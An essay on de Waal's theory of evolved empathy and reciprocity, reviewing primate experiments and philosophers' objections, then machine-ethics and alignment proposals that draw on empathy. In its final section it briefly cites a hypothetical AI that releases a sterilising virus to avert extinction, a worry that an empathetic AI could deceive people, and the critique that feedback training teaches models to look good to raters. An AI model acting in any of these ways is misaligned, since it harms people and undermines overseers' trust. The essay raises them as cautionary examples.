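# Frans de Waal's account of evolved empathy as a model for machine morality

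## De Waal's case that morality grows from empathy and reciprocity

Frans de Waal (1948–2024) was a Dutch-American primatologist who studied how apes and monkeys fight, make up, share food and comfort one another. He worked with the large chimpanzee colony at Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands, with monkeys in Wisconsin and bonobos in San Diego, and later at Emory University in Atlanta. Drawing on this work, he argued that human morality grew out of social emotions that other primates share. He set out this thesis in *Morality and the Social Instincts* (2003), his Tanner Lectures at Princeton University. A revised version became the main essay of *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), which also includes commentaries by the science writer Robert Wright and the philosophers Christine Korsgaard, Philip Kitcher and Peter Singer, along with de Waal's reply.

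Some writers on machine ethics, the field of building computers and robots that take moral considerations into account, have drawn on de Waal's ideas or similar ones. How far his ideas can help them depends on what he claimed, which was more limited than the slogan "apes are moral too".

### Veneer theory and the Darwinian alternative

De Waal argued against what he called *veneer theory*, the view that people are selfish by nature and morality is a thin cultural layer on top. He traced it to Thomas Henry Huxley, the Victorian biologist who defended Darwin. In an 1893 lecture at Oxford, Huxley compared humanity to a gardener forever pulling weeds and presented ethics as a victory over evolution. De Waal saw the same idea in the biologist George Williams, who called morality "an accidental capability" produced by a process that normally works against it, and in Richard Dawkins, who ended *The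 Selfish Gene* (1976) by saying that only humans can rebel against their genes.

De Waal objected first that veneer theorists never explain how ancestors who cared nothing for each other found the motive to become moral, or how they kept it up for generations. He compared this to a shoal of piranhas deciding to turn vegetarian. His second objection was that the evidence points against their view. If morality were a recent addition, one would expect moral judgement to sit in the newest parts of the brain, but imaging studies found activity in many areas, some of them very old. Children a little over one year old also comfort a family member who pretends to cry or choke, which is hard to reconcile with the old view that adults impose morality on a selfish child.

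The brain evidence is the weaker of these, because activity in an evolutionarily old emotional area while someone considers a dilemma could mean either that emotion drives the judgement or that it only accompanies it.

Some critics have questioned whether anyone holds veneer theory. The historian of psychology Maarten Derksen (2008), in *Perspectives on de Waal's Primates and Philosophers*, a forum in the journal *Current Anthropology*, argued that de Waal misread Huxley. In a "Prolegomena" written to answer his critics, Huxley traced conscience back to sympathy, an evolved tendency to reproduce other people's feelings in oneself, which is very close to de Waal's own starting point. Felix Warneken, a psychologist writing in the same forum, noticed that a table in de Waal's book lists the evidence for veneer theory as "none", and wondered whether such an easy target was a real position. Kitcher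 also suspected a straw man. Pigliucci (2007), in *Primates, philosophers and the biological basis of morality*, was more forgiving. He thought that perhaps nobody defends the theory under that name, but that biologists who explain away every kind act as disguised self-interest do seem to assume it. This seems about right, and little in de Waal's positive account depends on Huxley.

De Waal's positive account starts from Darwin, who wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that any animal with strong social instincts "would inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect came close to the human level. De Waal also draws on Edward Westermarck (1862–1939), a Swedish-speaking Finn who placed what he called the retributive emotions at the root of morality. These include resentment, which prompts revenge, and kindly feelings such as gratitude, which prompt the return of favours.

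De Waal took from both the idea of *building blocks* of morality, a term he had used earlier in Flack and de Waal (2000). The two main ones are empathy and reciprocity. A building block is a capacity rather than a behaviour. De Waal points out that ants share food, but probably from quite different urges than those that move chimpanzees or people, so food-sharing alone is weak evidence of such a capacity. The relevant capacities are tolerance, sensitivity to others' needs, and a memory for favours.

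### Empathy in layers

De Waal pictured empathy as a Russian doll, with simple mechanisms inside and more thoughtful ones around them.

The core of de Waal's account is the *perception-action model*, which he developed with the psychologist Stephanie Preston. In this model, perceiving another animal's emotional state reactivates the observer's stored representations of similar states it has been in, so the observer starts to feel something like what it sees. The effect is stronger if the observer knows that state from experience, and stronger still if the two are close. It can also be very fast. De Waal cites experiments in which people's facial muscles responded to pictures of expressions shown too briefly for them to notice.

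In *emotional contagion*, one individual's state produces a matching or related state in another. A toddler who cries because another toddler is crying shows contagion and perhaps nothing more.

In the next layer, *cognitive empathy*, the observer is still moved by the other's state but also looks for its cause and works out what the other needs. The observer must clearly distinguish self from other to understand that the distress it feels began in someone else. A child who fetches the crying toddler's lost toy is showing cognitive empathy. In de Waal's outermost layer, *attribution*, one fully adopts the other's point of view.

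De Waal held that the outer layers of empathy cannot exist without the inner ones, for two reasons. First, evolution builds on old structures rather than replacing them, so cognitive empathy in apes and humans must rest on emotional contagion. Second, it would be hard to explain why anyone helps if the other's trouble did not affect them at all. The first argument concerns how mammals evolved, so another kind of mind might still be able to work out what people need without first catching their feelings. The second applies more broadly, but helping requires only some motive, and de Waal does not show that only shared feeling could provide it.

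### Where the impulse to help comes from

If natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, a costly kindness needs explaining. De Waal relied on two standard explanations.

In *kin selection*, a gene that causes an animal to help its relatives can spread because the relatives are likely to carry copies of it. The biologist William Hamilton gave the condition in 1964 as rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their degree of relatedness. For full siblings r is one half, so selection favors helping when the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses.

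*Reciprocal altruism*, which Robert Trivers described in 1971, does not require the animals to be related. One animal helps another to its own disadvantage, and the other returns the favour later. Because of this delay, the help is altruistic until it is returned, unlike cooperation in which both animals gain at once. De Waal thought kin selection and reciprocal altruism explained enough without *group selection*, the idea that traits spread because groups with more cooperators outdo other groups. Young primates of one sex or the other tend to move to neighbouring groups, so genes keep flowing between groups.

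Three claims in the lectures matter most for anyone who wants to carry this account over to machines.

De Waal says that empathy and reciprocity are "indispensable" to morality but "by no means sufficient" to produce it as we know it, a concession he never withdrew. To show that they are indispensable, he points to psychopaths, who can act kindly without meaning to be kind. *Apes with a Moral Code?* (Carron, 2015) describes research that gives this some support. Young children say that pulling hair is wrong because it hurts, while psychopaths tend to say it is wrong because it isn't allowed. The psychopaths know the rule but seem to treat it as a convention, like raising your hand in class. This evidence is about humans with an emotional deficit, so it would be a stretch to apply it to every possible moral agent.

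He also claims that helping evolved because it benefited relatives and companions who could reciprocate, but that the impulse then "became divorced from the consequences that shaped its evolution", and people now help strangers who will never return the help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* explains that philosophers distinguish *biological altruism*, which is about effects on reproduction and requires no motive, from *psychological altruism*, which means caring about others for their own sake. The same entry gives a plausible account of how the first could have led to the second. If our ancestors rarely had friendly contact with outsiders, an undiscriminating concern for whoever was around would have mostly reached kin and partners, and it would have been less demanding than a finely tuned one. Someone who sends money to children in Darfur today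 may be acting on that old disposition, or may have thought about it and concluded that they should. The evolutionary story is still largely speculative, and showing that selection could have produced a disposition is much easier than showing that it did.

The last of the three is that a merciless process can produce kind organisms. De Waal accuses Huxley's heirs of a "monumental confusion between process and outcome" because they see that natural selection is harsh and conclude that its products must be nasty. That is a bad inference, but to refute it de Waal only needs to show that natural selection can produce kind animals. By his own account, it also produced the most asocial and competitive animals on Earth. Which kind it produces depends on how the animals live, especially whether they need each other to survive.

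### Westermarck's test and the philosophers' objections

Westermarck held that moral emotions differ from their non-moral relatives by their "disinterestedness, apparent impartiality, and flavour of generality". My anger at a person who cheated me is resentment. It becomes moral disapproval when I think that nobody ought to be treated that way. De Waal accepts this test and admits that humans go "radically further" here than other primates. He says that even the capuchin monkeys he made famous for refusing unequal rewards were protesting about their own treatment, not about how everybody should be treated.

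Korsgaard thinks the real difference between humans and other animals lies in how an agent comes to act, however kind its intentions. Humans can step back from a desire, ask whether it gives them a good reason to act, and then act or refrain because of the answer. She calls this *normative self-government*. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) later described it as the capacity to be motivated by the thought that one ought to do something, and held that non-rational animals lack it. The philosopher Emilian Mihailov points out that any account that defines morality by an outcome, such as helping, sharing or even empathy, leaves this capacity out. If Korsgaard is right, no amount of added sympathy would make an animal a moral agent.

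Pigliucci finds Korsgaard's picture out of step with science, since conscious reasoning may often just rationalise what we have already decided unconsciously. De Waal also liked this idea. But it can't explain every case, because people do change their minds after an argument, in ethics as in mathematics. Korsgaard's capacity exists even if this happens only some of the time.

Kitcher's objection is closer to biology. He is willing to grant that chimpanzees are psychological altruists. *Précis of The Ethical Project* (Kitcher, 2012) explains that such an animal brings its own wishes closer to those it perceives in another, and not because it expects a reward later. But altruism comes in many kinds, and Kitcher says it is premature to call human morality a "direct outgrowth" of what chimpanzees do until we know which kinds they have and which of those matter for morality. He also called animals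 "wantons", creatures that act on whichever impulse is strongest. Kitcher agrees with de Waal that there is nothing unnatural about ethics (Adams, 2012), but he doesn't think pointing out similarities between humans and other animals explains it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Kitcher's own proposal for the missing part. He suggests that early altruism was real but fragile, and that groups had to spend a great deal of time grooming and making peace to hold together. Our ancestors then acquired a capacity to make and follow rules, backed by guilt and resentment, which steadied their altruism and allowed much larger groups. Thousands of years of cultural change turned this into morality as we know it. On this account, rules appeared because empathy alone was never enough to keep the peace.

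Of the other two commentators, Wright suggested a "naturalistic" veneer theory, in which our moral intuitions are biological but emotions often bias them in our own favour. Singer thought de Waal underestimated the role of reason. He argued that counting is useful to an animal, but once you can count, logic leads to higher mathematics, which has no direct evolutionary benefit, and that impartial ethics may have developed in the same way.

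De Waal answered in an essay called "The Tower of Morality". As Warneken describes it in the *Current Anthropology* forum, the tower has three levels:

| Level | What it consists of | Other primates |
|---|---|---|
| Moral sentiments | Empathy and the other building blocks | Share it with humans |
| Social pressure | Pressure on individuals that strengthens the group's cohesion | Show some of it, as when apes make peace between others, but stay close to their own interests |
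| Moral reasoning | Reflection on one's own judgements and a search for consistency | Lack it |

De Waal concedes that the top level of the tower is almost entirely unique to humans: "We are the only ones to worry about why we think what we think." This grants much of what Korsgaard wanted, though de Waal would not agree that morality begins only at that level. It also leaves open how our ancestors got from the middle level to the top, and de Waal acknowledges in the lectures that the theory of that transition consists of "bits and pieces only". Carron objects that de Waal values Westermarck's impartial standpoint but never explains how our ancestors came by the abstract principles it requires.

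The reply also fits poorly with Westermarck's test. De Waal describes our duties as circles that begin with ourselves and our family and reach strangers and other species only when resources allow. He adds that we *ought* to favour the inner circles, because loyalty is a duty. Pigliucci expected most philosophers to object to this, though he found it harder to refute than he had thought. One can defend loyalty impartially by saying that everyone should look after their own, but that defence depends on reasoning about what is fair to all, which attachment to kin doesn't supply.

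De Waal had a better answer to Kitcher's "wantons", animals that simply follow their strongest urge, and he returned to it years later. De Waal (2013), in *Natural normativity*, argued that a dominance hierarchy is one large system of inhibitions, and that monkeys and apes can pass up a reward now for a better one later. He also argued that animals hold their relationships to a standard, repairing them after a fight much as a spider repairs her web. This is a good case against the idea that apes are wantons, but it doesn't answer Korsgaard's objection, since an animal can hold back out of fear or habit without any thought that it ought to. De Waal himself wrote that it is unclear whether animals feel an obligation to behave in a particular way. In the last year of his life, de Waal (2024), in *Introduction*, the opening piece of a journal issue on his work, said that he had never claimed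 a chimpanzee is a moral being in the way humans are.

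## What observations and experiments on primates show

The evidence for de Waal's claim that other primates share the building blocks of morality comes from observations and experiments. Some researchers watch animals that live in groups and record how they behave toward one another. This shows what apes and monkeys do unprompted, but usually doesn't establish why. Other researchers give an animal a choice and vary one condition at a time. These experiments are better at separating motives, though an ape working a lever in a test cage may not behave as it would in its usual surroundings.

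### Comfort after fights

After a chimpanzee loses a fight, a bystander will sometimes walk over and put an arm around the loser. De Waal called this *consolation*, and he and Angeline van Roosmalen first documented it in 1979 from hundreds of observations after fights. He distinguished it from reconciliation, in which the opponents make up. Reconciling repairs a useful relationship, whereas a bystander could probably walk away without losing anything.

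In 1996, de Waal and Filippo Aureli tested whether friendly contact from bystanders after a fight relieves distress. If it does, bystanders should offer it more to victims than to aggressors, and more to victims of serious attacks than of mild ones. De Waal reports that both predictions held. Using the same method, the researchers then found no consolation in macaques, which surprised them because similar studies had found reconciliation in many species.

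De Waal's explanation was that consoling takes cognitive empathy, which needs a clear sense of self that apes have and monkeys lack. Apes, unlike monkeys, recognise themselves in mirrors.

This explanation now looks less plausible. In *Within-species variation eclipses between-species differences in Pan consolation* (2025), Brooker, Webb and colleagues, including de Waal, pointed to reports of consolation in rodents, elephants, ravens and Tonkean macaques, an unusually tolerant macaque species. They also noted that young apes console the most, which is odd if consolation requires sophisticated thinking. Perhaps the hierarchy among the macaques in the 1996 study was too harsh for a bystander to approach a victim safely.

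Brooker and colleagues watched 40 bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 50 chimpanzees at one in Zambia, following each victim for five minutes after a fight or an outburst of distress. Bystanders offered comfort in 127 of 276 cases (46 percent). The team had expected bonobos to console more because of their gentler reputation, but found no difference between the species. They did not make the usual comparison with the same animal at a similar time the next day, so the count includes some contacts that would have happened anyway. They estimate that these make up about 12 percent of the chimpanzee cases and 20 percent of the bonobo cases. They cite much lower rates for wild chimpanzees, around 22 percent of conflicts in one Tanzanian community and 3.3 percent in a Ugandan one. The Ugandan rate was not significantly higher than the rate in the matched comparison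 periods.

Consolation does occur, but inconsistently, and its motive is unclear. *Affiliation as a Social Tension Buffer in the Aftermath of Street Fights* (2026) notes that primates who watch a fight become anxious themselves, and that consoling may calm the consoler as well as the victim. De Waal and Aureli's predictions can't rule this out, since a badly beaten victim would presumably upset a bystander more. *Impact of Aggression on Bystanders* (2025) notes that chimpanzee bystanders approach victims more often when the opponents have not made up, so some researchers regard consolation as a substitute for reconciliation. The self-calming explanation does little harm to de Waal's account of emotional contagion, which is about catching another's distress, but it does weaken consolation as evidence of cognitive empathy.

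### Food for grooming

De Waal's best evidence for reciprocity comes from a captive chimpanzee colony. His team recorded who groomed whom in the morning. Around noon they gave the colony two tightly bound bundles of leafy branches and logged nearly 7,000 interactions over the food. If A had groomed B that morning, B was more likely than usual to share with A.

B shared more with the groomer in particular, and directed more of its aggressive protests at chimpanzees who had not groomed it. This does not fit the explanation that grooming, being pleasant, simply put B in a good mood and made it more generous to everyone. The food came half an hour to two hours after the grooming, so B must have kept some memory of the favour for that long.

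In the data, one favour made another more likely, and de Waal proposes that the resulting attitude, which he calls gratitude, connected them. This is reasonable, but a simpler lingering fondness for whoever groomed an ape last would produce the same records. Most of the sharing was also passive, with the owner letting another ape take some food rather than handing it over.

### What an anecdote is worth

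Kuni, a bonobo at Twycross Zoo in England, caught a starling. Her keeper urged her to let it go. She climbed the tallest tree, spread the bird's wings and threw it towards the barrier. It fell short, and she guarded it for a long time against a curious juvenile. De Waal points out that throwing the animal from a tree would have been no help to another bonobo but was roughly right for a bird, so Kuni seemed to have some idea of what a bird needs.

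Anecdotes can show an animal helping in a situation so new to it that experimenters would struggle to set it up. Cognitive empathy should make such help possible. Sanjida O'Connell analysed thousands of such reports and found that chimpanzees often seemed to understand another's emotional state, while monkeys showed more limited forms of empathy. But even a large collection of reports is biased, because people retell the touching stories and nobody counted how many apes caught birds and pulled them apart.

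Anecdotes deserve more weight when they describe something that happened repeatedly. Nadezhda Ladygina-Kohts, who raised a young chimpanzee in Moscow, found that she could get him off the roof by pretending to cry when calling and pleading had failed. Though anecdotes like these can't replace a study, they give researchers good reason to run one.

### Monkeys that went hungry

In 1964 two teams, led by Wechkin and Masserman, taught rhesus monkeys to pull a chain for food, then set the chain to also shock another monkey. One monkey stopped pulling for five days and another for twelve. In a 1959 experiment by Church, rats had also stopped pressing a lever that shocked a neighbour, but they soon got used to it.

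This result shows more plainly than any other that a monkey will accept serious hardship when another is in pain. It does not show that the monkey cared about its companion's welfare, since a screaming, convulsing neighbour is unpleasant to be near. An experiment in which the monkey could eat out of sight and hearing of the victim would help to distinguish concern from aversion. The distinction hardly matters for emotional contagion, for which the evidence is strong.

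### Cucumbers and grapes

The most famous experiment in this field is also the most contested. Sarah Brosnan and de Waal published it as *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003). They placed two capuchin monkeys side by side. The experimenter handed each in turn a token, which the monkey could give back for food, with 25 exchanges per monkey in a session. The subject always got cucumber, which capuchins normally accept. What happened next door varied, and Duncan (2003), in *Yerkes study*, a report from de Waal's university, gave the results:

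| Test | What happened next door | Exchanges the subject completed |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Partner traded a token for cucumber | 95% |
| Inequity | Partner traded a token for a grape | 60% |
| Effort control | Partner got a grape for free | 20% |
| Food control | A grape was visible, but no monkey got it | 55% |

The last row shows that the monkeys refused about as often when no monkey got the grape as when a partner earned it, which suggests that they were reacting to the sight of better food rather than to unfair treatment. Brosnan and de Waal answered in *Nature* (*Brosnan and de Waal reply*, 2004) that refusals rose over a session when a partner was eating the grapes and fell when the grapes were only on show. This difference was not significant in their original statistical test, but it was in a re-analysis. Brosnan and de Waal (2014) wrote that the monkeys "mostly ignored" better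 food that was merely visible, which is hard to reconcile with the 55 percent completion rate in that condition.

It is also unclear what a capuchin could achieve by refusing the cucumber. In the ultimatum game, which economists use to study human fairness, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it costs the responder money but makes the outcome equal, because both players get nothing. A capuchin that throws away its cucumber has nothing while its partner still has the grape. Fletcher (2008), following an objection by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, explains that this makes the inequality worse, and that a monkey trying to reduce it should eat the cucumber.

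Brosnan and de Waal replied that their monkeys had no way of changing the division. They wanted to know whether capuchins react to a worse deal at all, which they regard as a precursor of the human response. They treated giving something up to change another's outcome as a separate, further step. This is a fair defence of a smaller claim. A habit of refusing bad deals could also benefit an animal in the wild, if it drives the animal to find a better partner. In the laboratory, though, a human hands out the food, so the partner has done nothing wrong.

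Jan Engelmann and colleagues followed up this point in an experiment with chimpanzees, which Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) describe and repeat in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*. Either a person or a machine handed out the poorer food, with or without a partner next door. The chimpanzees refused more when a person handed out the food, whether or not there was a partner. If they disliked inequality, a partner should have made them refuse more. They seemed instead to be disappointed in the human.

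In 2024 Ritov, Völter and colleagues, in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, combined the raw data from 23 studies of this type, with 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. They asked three questions of the data:

- Do animals refuse more when a partner gets a better deal? The odds of refusal were about 1.3 times as high, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).
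- Do they refuse more when better food is on show, whoever gets it? Here the odds were about 1.7 times as high, which was significant (p = 0.03).
- When better food is on show, does it matter that a partner gets it? It made no difference on average (p = 0.99).

The third result is the most damaging, because only this comparison isolates the effect of the partner's good fortune. People in equivalent tests do react to it. Still, finding no evidence of an effect doesn't show that there is none. For capuchins, the third comparison rests on 30 animals, and the estimate is compatible with anything from slightly fewer refusals to more than double the odds of refusal. Ritov and colleagues also left out all research on dogs, as well as experiments in which animals work together. But they found no significant effect even among the species that earlier studies had reported as averse to inequity.

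The bonobo study, published a few months later, had mixed results. In the plain token exchange, the odds that a bonobo would trade were about three times higher when its partner got the same food than when the partner got better food. In the machine version, bonobos refused most when a partner was present to receive the better reward, as inequity aversion predicts. But when a human distributed the rewards, the partner's presence did not increase refusals. This contradicts the first experiment, and Radovanović and colleagues, who tested six bonobos, say they have no good explanation. In 2026, Brosnan and colleagues found that chimpanzees tested in a group respond differently to a worse deal depending on the quality of the food and their relationships with those present.

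My reading of this literature would be too generous if it were "monkeys have a sense of fairness".

Monkeys and apes clearly dislike getting worse food than they can see on offer. It remains unproven that they compare what they get with what a companion gets, and bonobos are the best remaining candidates for doing so. De Waal himself pointed out that even in the original experiment, the monkey with the grapes never shared them to make the outcome more equal.

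### Feeding a neighbour at no cost

Researchers can test concern for others more directly by letting one ape decide what another gets. Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005), in *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, offered chimpanzees two options, one that fed only the chooser and one that also fed a neighbour. The chooser got the same food either way. Science News' *Chimps indifferent to others’ welfare* put the sample at 18 adults from two sites. The chimpanzees at one site chose the generous option 48 percent of the time, and just as often when the neighbouring enclosure was empty. The review *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* lists a similar experiment by Jensen and colleagues, which included a choice between feeding the partner and feeding nobody. They also found no effect of the partner.

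De Waal told National Geographic that these researchers had mistaken a failure to find generosity for proof of its absence. The apes had to work complicated equipment, often sat far apart and could not communicate. He and Victoria Horner designed a simpler test in 2011 with seven adult female chimpanzees. According to Live Science's *Like Humans, Chimps Show Selfless Behaviors*, the generous option gave both apes a piece of banana wrapped in noisy paper, so that the chooser could hear her partner eating. All seven preferred it. They were especially generous to partners who waited patiently or drew attention to themselves gently, which counts against the idea that they shared only to stop their partners from pestering them.

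The psychologist Michael Tomasello called the results "uninterpretable" in The New York Times (2011). Horner's team had run the control sessions last, and the chimpanzees might have tired of the generous option by then.

Later results lean towards Tomasello, though not all the way:

- *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* describes apes that understood the apparatus well enough to feed themselves reliably. They slightly favoured the generous side, but not once the researchers controlled for the amount of food on each side, so they had probably just gone for the bigger pile.
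- In two experiments that the University of Birmingham's *Chimpanzees are 'indifferent' when it comes to altruism* reports, chimpanzees showed neither helpfulness nor spite.
- Bonobos did no better. In *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, they chose the generous option in 53 percent of tests and 49 percent of controls.
- Chimpanzee mothers and their offspring did much better in *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, choosing to feed both in 79 percent of cases. When they had to choose between feeding themselves and feeding the other, they fed themselves.

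Chimpanzees seem more helpful when another ape needs help. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, found basic forms of helping. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees could pull out a peg to send a reward to another chimpanzee. They did so more often when the other was there and asking for it. Tomasello's summary was that chimpanzees help when they lose little by it but don't give up food. That fits most of these results and is consistent with de Waal's theory, because an ape that responds to visible need may feel nothing in particular about a neighbour who is doing fine.

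### Which building blocks hold up, and for whom

Emotional contagion has the strongest support, from both observations and experiments in several species. Reciprocity is well supported in chimpanzees. The evidence includes grooming records, and *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees became more generous after others had been generous to them. Apes probably have some cognitive empathy too, although the evidence depends more on helping tests and striking single cases than de Waal's use of consolation suggests. The evidence for fairness is the weakest of the four, and a theory of moral evolution would be better off not relying on it.

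When primates do show concern for others, they tend to favour those they know. The rhesus monkeys in the 1964 experiment held back more from shocking familiar companions than strangers. Among the bonobos Brooker and colleagues watched, the odds of a bystander consoling a maternal relative were roughly ten times the odds for anyone else, though the margin of error is wide. Kinship had no clear effect among the chimpanzees, but bystanders favoured those they spent the most time with. The perception-action model predicts this bias, because in the model closeness strengthens the empathic response.

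Bonobos are a partial exception to this limit. Wild groups often meet peacefully, and members of different groups sometimes groom each other or share food, whereas chimpanzees tend to be hostile to outsiders and sometimes kill them. Nearly all the experiments paired animals that already lived together, so they provide little evidence of how an ape would treat a stranger in need. None of the experiments showed anything close to the disinterested concern that Westermarck required of a moral emotion.

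## The arguments from evolved morality to machine morality

De Waal wrote about apes and people, and the arguments about machines came from others. A few philosophers first asked how one might build a computer that behaves morally. AI researchers joined them later, mostly because they worried about systems more capable than their makers. Few in either group cite de Waal, and some whose arguments most resemble his don't mention him.

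### Building morality in, or letting it develop

The philosopher Colin Allen, the technology ethicist Wendell Wallach and their collaborator Iva Smit supplied much of the vocabulary of machine ethics. In 2000 Allen and two co-authors coined the phrase *artificial moral agent* for the kind of computer or robot the field aims to build.

*Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) describes two ways to build a machine that can make moral decisions. With a *top-down approach*, engineers design the system to apply an ethical theory or a set of rules, such as utilitarianism or the golden rule. With a *bottom-up approach*, they let the system acquire moral behaviour through learning, development or simulated evolution, for example by rewarding it when it does something praiseworthy.

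Top-down design suits narrow jobs. Wallach thought the four duties of medical ethics (respect, autonomy, beneficence and non-maleficence) might be enough for a medical system, and cost-benefit reasoning for a financial one. Outside such domains, rules conflict, and the machine may lack the information its theory needs or get stuck in an endless calculation. In many of Isaac Asimov's stories, three sensible-looking laws for robots fail in roughly this way. Engineers would also have to choose among moral theories that philosophers have debated for three thousand years.

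A bottom-up design doesn't require anyone to write down a moral theory. Wallach hoped that skills acquired this way would fit well with the rest of the system, and that engineers could copy a machine that had completed its moral education instead of teaching each new one. His models were evolution, children's moral development, and Aristotle's idea that people become virtuous through experience. Stenseke, in a thesis at Lund University, also favours bottom-up development and proposes a framework based on virtue ethics.

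However, somebody still has to decide what to reward. In another article, Wallach (2007) asked how anyone would specify the survival of the "most moral". He also suspected that greed may be essential to evolution, in which case simulated evolution could give computers a motive they otherwise lack.

Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, expected that sophisticated moral machines might need a *hybrid approach*, which joins learned dispositions with explicit principles. They sketched one using LIDA, a computer model of human cognition from Stan Franklin's group. In LIDA, many small programs scan the current situation, and thousands of them could look for morally relevant features. Programs that find related things form coalitions, which compete for attention. LIDA then broadcasts the winning coalition's content to the whole system, which selects an action. Franklin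 estimates that this cycle repeats five to ten times a second. A quick emotional judgement takes about one cycle. Deliberation takes many, but it can gradually reshape later quick judgements.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, combines the two approaches. Most of it explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and a few firm rules cover especially high-stakes cases. People wrote the principles, as in top-down design, but the model acquires them through training.

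De Waal also called his view "bottom-up", but he meant that moral judgement rests on older emotions, whereas in machine ethics the term describes how a system gets its behaviour. A program that learns by trial and error to follow hospital privacy rules is bottom-up in Wallach's sense, though it may have nothing like an emotion. An engineer could also hand-code a robot to produce a distress signal when it detects crying, and make all its later decisions depend on that signal. The robot would then have de Waal's structure without having learned anything. So evidence that moral behaviour can be learned doesn't support de Waal's theory, and his theory is no reason to prefer learning over programming.

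### What machine ethics took from de Waal

In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), Allen said that he was not an ethicist and had mostly worked on animal cognition before he turned to machine ethics. But his first question in the new field was whether a computer could calculate what Kant's or Bentham's theory requires, which is far removed from the study of animals.

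The early papers do not cite de Waal. The references in *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) include Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton on the evolution of cooperation, Brian Skyrms on the evolution of the social contract, and E. O. Wilson's *Sociobiology*, which proposed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recalls, that ethics be "removed temporarily from the hands of the philosophers". A longer joint paper from 2008 lists the neurologist Antonio Damasio on emotion and reason. Wallach's references in 2010 include de Waal's *Good Natured* (1996) and Flack and de Waal's paper on the building blocks of morality.

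Evolution therefore entered machine ethics mainly through game theory, which studies which behaviours benefit those who adopt them. A player using tit for tat, Axelrod and Hamilton's best-known strategy, cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move, which a program can do in a few lines of code. By de Waal's standard, such a program reciprocates only in the sense that ants share food.

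Wallach and Allen themselves warned in *Moral Machines* (2009) that agents whose moral capacities evolve in a virtual world may not make good decisions in the physical one. Peter Danielson, who had studied simulated moral agents since the early 1990s, replied in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* that many software agents never have to leave the virtual world.

Danielson's larger complaint was that the book's focus on human morality as a model seemed "under-motivated". Human ethics is general-purpose, and a robot with one job may need much less. A military robot, for instance, could follow the agreed rules of war without anyone settling which ethical theory is true. Human ethics also treats moral agents as equals, but robots are expendable, so a robot can't plead self-defence as a soldier can. Engineers also can't know what to build until they know who will be responsible. For example, trucks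 increasingly carry data recorders because fleet owners want evidence about their drivers, but few private cars have them because owners have little interest in recording evidence against themselves.

The point about single-purpose robots matters less now that people use one language model for everything from homework to medical questions, but the point about equality still holds. Danielson proposed learning from how we deal with lesser moral agents such as dogs. People trust a dog to follow some rules under some temptations, while its owner stays responsible. This proposal is closer to de Waal's account than it looks, because such a dog has social dispositions and inhibitions but no moral reasoning.

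### Empathy as a route to alignment

*Alignment* is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Critics object that this teaches a model to look good to its raters, and several propose giving it something like empathy.

Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021), in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, write, "All machines by default are psychopaths." They imagine an AI that calculates a 60 percent chance of human extinction if the population keeps growing at its current rate, and releases a virus that sterilises half the people who catch it. Most people would recoil, and Gonier and colleagues think they would do so because they imagine the effect on themselves and those they love, without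 needing a theory of autonomy. They draw on neuroscience and on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work on moral emotions. The example shows that a bare calculation of survival odds leaves something out, but not that empathy has to supply it, since a rule against sterilising people without their consent would also stop the virus.

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, come closest to de Waal's evolutionary account. They trace morality to mammals' care for their offspring, which gradually extended to mates, kin and groups. They take this from the philosopher Patricia Churchland's *Braintrust* and don't cite de Waal. They want to build an AI with a sense of its own body and experiences, then add an understanding of other minds and the ability to share feelings. They expect moral intuition and reasoning to follow. This order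 differs from de Waal's Russian doll model, in which emotional contagion is the core and a clear distinction between self and other comes later.

Zeng and colleagues don't rely on empathy alone. An AI that understands people well could use that understanding to deceive them, and its sense of justice may not match what people want in a dilemma. The researchers therefore add human oversight and red lines, which makes their approach a hybrid.

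Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, does cite de Waal, though only once and under a garbled title. The reference is to Preston and de Waal's 2002 paper on empathy, and it supports one stage in a plan for training a language model. Hewson defines kindness as maximising the rewards of everyone the model knows. In slightly simplified notation, the model should choose its actions to maximise

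Σⱼ E[ Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ Rⱼ(k) ]

Here Rⱼ(k) is the reward person j receives at time k, the inner sum runs from the present time t onwards, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. E marks an expected value, because the model can only estimate what will happen. The outer sum adds this up for everyone the model has information about.

To train this in conversation, the model writes a message and then swaps the name labels to read the exchange from the other person's side. It predicts how that person would respond and how rewarding they would find it, and this predicted reward adjusts the model. The method assumes that other people's rewards resemble the model's own. This assumption echoes the perception-action model, but apes have similar bodies and needs, and it is far from clear that a language model's rewards resemble anyone's. Hewson has not tested the proposal, which depends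 on knowing what other people find rewarding, and admits that it doesn't explain how to work this out.

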